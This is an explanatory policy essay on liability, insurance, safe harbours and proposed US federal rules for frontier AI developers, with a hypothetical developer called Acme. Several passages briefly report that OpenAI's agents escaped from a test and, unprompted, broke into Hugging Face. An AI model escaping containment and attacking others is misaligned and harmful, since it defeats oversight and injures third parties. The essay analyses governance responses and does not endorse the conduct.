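Some insurers are selling specialised cover instead. Munich Re has offered it since 2018 for AI that performs worse than its maker promised, and the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits AI agents against its own safety standard before it insures them. Some scholars hope insurers will regulate AI privately in this way, but the policies mostly cover errors, leaks and poor performance at businesses that use AI, and aren't designed for a pandemic.

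Frontier developers can buy very little insurance relative to the harm they could cause. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. A payout of $300 million would pay for 3% of the damage from a $10 billion blackout. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. This would give them more reason to be careful than insurance would, but it would not add to what victims could collect.

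Insurers' main worry is that one mistake could affect thousands of customers at once. They can cover house fires because few houses burn down on the same day, whereas a flaw in a popular model is present everywhere people use it. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI developer's error that led to thousands of claims. Excluding AI from policies is sensible for insurers, but it leaves smaller businesses exposed. If a hospital agrees in a contract to cover a developer's liability and its own insurer excludes AI, the hospital may be unable to pay the claims of patients injured by the model.

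## Proposals that combine the three targets

Lawsuits and insurance can't cover the largest disasters on their own, so most recent proposals combine liability with safety rules. The way a proposal combines the two determines who pays when a company has followed the rules and its model still causes harm.

### What compliance is worth in court

Breaking a safety rule weakens a company's defense in court. In many American states, a breach of a safety law counts as negligence in itself if legislators wrote the law to prevent that kind of accident. In others, it is only evidence of negligence. Either way, the victim must prove that the breach caused the harm.

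Obeying a rule usually helps a company less than breaking it hurts, because American courts tend to treat compliance only as evidence of care. Legislators can give compliance more weight by telling courts to presume that a compliant company was careful unless the victim proves otherwise, or by making compliance a complete defence. Michigan protected the makers of federally approved drugs in roughly this way for nearly three decades. A safe harbour can go further by blocking a whole category of claims, even if the standard the company met did not cover the precaution in dispute.

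Suppose Acme, the imaginary developer, publishes a safety framework, runs every required test and passes its audit. A gang still gets past the model's safeguards and causes a $10 billion blackout. The $30 million precaution from the earlier example would have halved the risk, but no rule required it.

| How the law treats Acme's compliance | Does Acme pay the victims? |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant (strict liability) | Yes |
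| Evidence of care | Yes, if they convince the court that a careful developer would have bought the precaution |
| Presumption of care | Only if they have enough proof to overcome the presumption |
| Complete defence | No |
| Safe harbour for misuse by users | No, unless an exception applies, for example because Acme was reckless |

The gang owes damages in every case but almost certainly can't pay them, so when Acme doesn't pay, the loss stays with the victims and their insurers.

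These rules also affect whether Acme buys the precaution. Suppose Acme could pay the damages in full, and that skipping the precaution creates a 1% chance of causing the blackout, after which Acme would have a 50% chance of losing in court. Skipping it costs Acme $50 million in expected damages, so Acme spends the $30 million, provided that doing so protects it from liability. If a presumption of care cuts its chance of losing to 20%, skipping costs only $20 million and Acme takes the risk. Under a safe harbour, skipping costs nothing. The standard behind a safe harbour therefore has to include every precaution worth taking, because the threat of lawsuits no longer gives the company a reason to find any that it omits.

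### Private certification with a safe harbour

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary safe harbour for developers. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that met one body's standards and passed its yearly audits would be protected from tort claims over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers.

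It also would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if, for example, one of its models escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. A year later OpenAI's agents did escape from a test, and under this scheme Hugging Face could still have sued.

The case for protecting developers from misuse claims rests on a comparison with other basic technologies. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. Intelligence has even more uses than a telephone, so almost any crime might count as a foreseeable result of selling it. Ball adds that only about half of the money from American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Ball also argues that one bad ruling could set the American industry back months in its competition with China.

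The comparison is weaker than it looks. A phone company doesn't listen to calls, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for people who keep making them. Ball also acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Those industries can't opt out of regulation, but an AI developer could decline certification and accept the risk of lawsuits. A start-up with few assets might well do so because it has little to lose. The scheme would therefore appeal more to rich companies than to those that liability already fails to deter.

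Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier, as New Zealand's builders did. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end protection for all of its clients. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But officials might hesitate to expose several large developers to lawsuits because of one company's accident.

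One variant would end the safe harbour, or reduce it to a presumption of care, when property damage exceeded $500 million. This is a considerable improvement, because Acme would again have a reason to prevent a $10 billion blackout. But if protection ended completely, a certified developer would owe nothing for a $499 million accident and might owe the full amount for a $501 million one, so the two sides would fight over the damage estimate. The variant would also restore liability for the disasters that companies are least able to pay for.

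When the paper came out, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI and already supported having private certifiers do this work.

### Competing private regulators

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) also proposes licensing private bodies, but would require developers to use them. The government would set a target, such as that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than it is without AI. Licensed private regulators would turn the target into tests and procedures, and compete for developers' business. A developer without a regulator would face penalties, and a regulator that missed the government's target could lose its licence.

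Hadfield calls these targets outcomes, but a regulator could enforce them before anyone was hurt, so the biological one is a capability-based rule. The argument for the design is that officials can judge results even when they don't know the best way to achieve them, and that competition would draw money and talent into inventing better tests. FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, is an existing model, although it has no competitors.

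However, officials can't easily judge this result. Even the laboratory trial with novices did not establish whether AI had helped them, so a private regulator could have missed the government's target by a wide margin without that trial proving it.

The market would also be very small. If three private regulators shared six frontier developers equally, each would lose half its customers when one client left. Few regulators in that position would be strict. Hadfield replies that a captured regulator risks losing its licence and with it all its customers, and that public agencies are open to capture too. Both points are fair, but the scheme then depends on the government catching lax regulators, which takes much of the expertise it was supposed to find outside government. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the companies choosing its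 own regulator.

### The federal proposals

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary, Khan (2026) highlights the blueprint's central requirement, that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

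The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors to judge both whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they followed them. That goes beyond California's SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that developers would have to be audited every six months and report critical incidents even if they caused no actual harm. The draft would therefore probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's blueprint asked only for reports of incidents involving deployed models, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

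In July the two representatives and four colleagues turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill would also make this the only way federal officials could restrict a model on such grounds. That limit matters because, as ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* complained in August, the Trump administration was already regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

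ARI's own plan is the strictest on standards. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and government examiners would check every covered developer. Senior officials could order a dangerous activity stopped, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. Companies may avoid looking for dangers, so the plan would never penalise a developer merely for truthfully disclosing how far AI had automated its research.

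Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out another plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would add a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

Meanwhile, the White House has relied on promises. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

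| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's certification, 2025 | Developer opts in | Meet a private body's standards; yearly audit | Loss of the safe harbour |
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Government decides which developers need a regulator | Meet a licensed private regulator's requirements | Penalties for having no regulator |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | "Most capable" models and large developers, with no numbers | Federal evaluation before release; safety framework; yearly audit | Penalties not specified; no power to block release |
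| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; audit every six months | Up to $1 million a day; court orders |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Several tiers, by revenue and development spending | Reports on new models; outside assessment for the largest developers | Emergency suspension; up to $10 million per violation per day for breaches of the emergency provisions |
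| ARI's blueprint, August 2026 | At least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year on training | Meet federal standards; government examination | Penalties; emergency halt |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Company signs | Internal safety team; outside auditor; board oversight | None |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Risk assessments; outside testing; evaluators inside companies; the wait | Government can block risky training |

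Nearly all of these proposals would have someone outside the company check its safety work, and all would impose some duties before any harm occurs. OpenAI, Anthropic and a group that campaigns for tougher rules all want binding federal law. Their agreement makes such a law more likely to pass, but it is little evidence that the law would work. Several of the proposals are partly based on the same state laws, and leading developers already do much of what the proposals would require. Nobody has yet tried any of the designs on a frontier developer, although the accord's audits should soon provide some experience.

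### Who can stop a model?

The proposals differ most on whether officials could stop a model. OpenAI would leave that decision with developers, which suits a company that releases models often. In June, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse releases that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could afford expensive testing more easily than a small rival could. But a delay before release would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic.

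The effect of OpenAI's deadline depends on what happens if it passes before an evaluation is finished. Suppose CAISI has 30 days for each evaluation and enough staff for two at a time. If four developers submit models in the same week, two could reach the public without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors for about five leading developers, when government staff could do the work.

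The choice of auditor also affects who pays after an accident. The Great American AI Act draft would protect auditors from claims over models they had audited. ARI would give auditors some protection while government examiners were doing the same checks, but less once the public relied mainly on private auditors. If Congress combined the draft's immunity with Ball's safe harbour, victims of misuse could not sue the developer or the auditor who had wrongly approved the developer's safeguards.

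### What a 90-day wait would buy

If Acme had needed to wait 90 days after it finished training in June, its engineers could not have used the model to build the next one until late September, long after the alarming test in July. But the wait would not have stopped the October release unless someone had also acted on the test result.

The extra time is more useful for some dangers than for others. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability in days or weeks. The laboratory trial with novices ran from June to August, so 90 days would be about enough to run a similar trial but not to analyse the results.

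The drawback is slower research. If Acme built two generations of models a year, a 90-day wait for each would keep its best model out of AI research for about half the year, though its staff could continue working with older models. Competitors outside American jurisdiction would not have to wait. Epoch AI put the best downloadable model at the time, a Chinese one, six to seven months behind in cyberattack ability, so a 90-day delay could use up as much as half of the American lead. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what developers would do with the time. Without required tests, it would slow research for little benefit.

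### Federal law and the state experiments

Under OpenAI's blueprint, Congress would replace state laws on frontier safety with a single federal system. One set of rules would be simpler to follow. The change would also free OpenAI from state laws that already carry penalties and replace them with federal duties, many of which don't yet have agreed tests. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws first, there could be a period with no working rules.

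The Great American AI Act draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress had passed it in early 2027, the ban would have lasted until 2030. California is due to publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027, and Illinois's audits start in 2028, so the ban would have stopped both states' requirements before anyone could learn much from them.

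Differences between state laws have produced some of the best evidence about regulation in other industries. Researchers could measure the effects of caps on malpractice damages and toxic-chemical planning laws only because some states had them and others didn't. Comparing states is less informative for frontier AI, because the same few developers operate in every state and will probably follow the strictest law everywhere. Even without a comparison group, Illinois could find out whether competent auditors exist and what they discover.

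The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the new bill, acknowledges that the draft was heavily criticised. The sponsors later narrowed this part. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would still let them protect consumers and children. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since the bill went to committee on 23 July. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to start again. ARI's proposal would let states go beyond the federal minimum, and the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

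The draft would preserve ordinary tort claims and state laws that apply to every industry, so California could probably still have brought its nuisance case against OpenAI.

### Uses or inputs?

The draft would also have left states free to regulate how people use AI, and some people think most regulation should target use. The same knowledge of biology helps a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. A rule about the model tends to restrict both, while a rule about uses can restrict the terrorist alone. A rule about uses can also apply whichever model the terrorist has, including a small, foreign or downloaded one that no compute threshold would cover.

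If companies that sell synthetic DNA had to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, they could stop someone from making a virus even if a model had given that person perfect instructions. Power companies and hospitals could also strengthen their defences without knowing which model an attacker might use. Rules like these would not require anyone to count FLOP or decide whether a capability test was sound, and they would remain useful after dangerous abilities had spread far beyond the leading developers.

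Such rules work best where a criminal needs something from a law-abiding business, and hackers often don't. In the Hugging Face break-in, nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone, so there was no misuse to forbid. Ball doesn't reject use-based rules but thinks they are insufficient at the frontier and liable to become onerous. Hadfield points out that governments regulate the electricity supply as well as the appliances that run on it.

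Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that rules should shift away from products and their results and towards the inputs: the companies that build AI, their computing power, and research on controlling models. Part of the argument is that liability is based only on harm, so a developer whose model tutors millions of children gets no credit for that when the same model helps a criminal. It becomes harder to blame either a user or a developer for what agents do as the agents act more independently. Rules about products also miss models that a company uses only internally.

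The last point is the strongest, and the break-in supports it. The point about benefits is mainly an objection to strict liability, because a court deciding a negligence case can consider a precaution's drawbacks, including the useful things the model could no longer do. Leicht also cites the possible effect of smartphones on teenagers' mental health, which no single product launch caused. But a regulator overseeing Apple's design of the iPhone would very probably not have predicted that effect either.

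Leicht accepts that a focus on inputs would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that narrower rules might have prevented. Lawmakers could avoid some of these harms if Congress regulated the few companies that build frontier models while states and existing agencies dealt with particular uses. Most of the federal proposals would leave states and agencies room to do so.
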